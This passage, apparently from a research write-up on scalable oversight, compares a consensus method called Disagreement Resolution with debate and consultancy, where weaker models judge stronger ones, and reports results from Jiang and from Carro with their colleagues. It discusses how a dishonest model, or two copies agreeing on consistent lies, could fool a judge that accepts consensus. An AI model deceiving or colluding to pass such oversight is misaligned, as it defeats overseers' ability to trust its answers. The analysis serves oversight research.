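| Stronger model's first answer, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 13 points overall and in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and test. But it did worse than always accepting the first answer from Claude or Kimi. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, it also did worse than double consultancy, where the models argue separately.

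The last row depends on one model being right more often than the other, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a subset of questions where each model was right about half the time. Averaged over the 12 combinations, Disagreement Resolution scored 59% and debate 42%. Always trusting the same model would have scored about 50%, so the exchange in Disagreement Resolution helped the models find the right answer more often.

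In debate, the judge scored below the 50% it would have got by picking randomly between the two answers, so it must often have chosen a third answer or favoured the wrong side. Debate was eight points worse than double consultancy in the main experiment, whereas Arnesen and colleagues found the opposite with trained debaters. The models' replies to each other seem to have confused these judges.

This is not a fair test of trained debaters, because Jiang and colleagues used prompted models and showed the judge each model's first argument, without best-of-N selection. Selecting more persuasive arguments made little difference in Disagreement Resolution, but they report no such test for debate. Training might teach debaters to write replies that a weak judge can follow. It would have to help a lot, though, and self-play improved accuracy by only four points in the reading experiment. The result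 also depends on the judge. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Disagreement Resolution led debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about three points for stronger ones.

The two methods also rely on the judge to different degrees. The models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the models had agreed on the right answer. That is useful if the models are honest but sometimes mistaken, which Jiang and colleagues assume is generally the case. They say that a fundamentally dishonest model would make both methods vulnerable. But debate is supposed to give each debater a reason to expose a dishonest opponent, a safeguard that a method ending in agreement lacks.

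Even honest models can persuade each other to abandon correct answers. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a question after some had been given a true belief and others a false one. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also paired different models, which may have helped them in the same way. Self-play uses two copies of one model, which are more likely to share mistakes.

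Training with rewards from the judge would make this problem worse, because a judge that accepts nearly every consensus would reward two copies of a model for agreeing on anything, including the consistent pair of lies that Irving and colleagues warned about in 2018. Jiang and colleagues leave training to future work. A fair comparison would train models with both methods, using the same amount of computation and the same weak judge, and would include a deceptive model.
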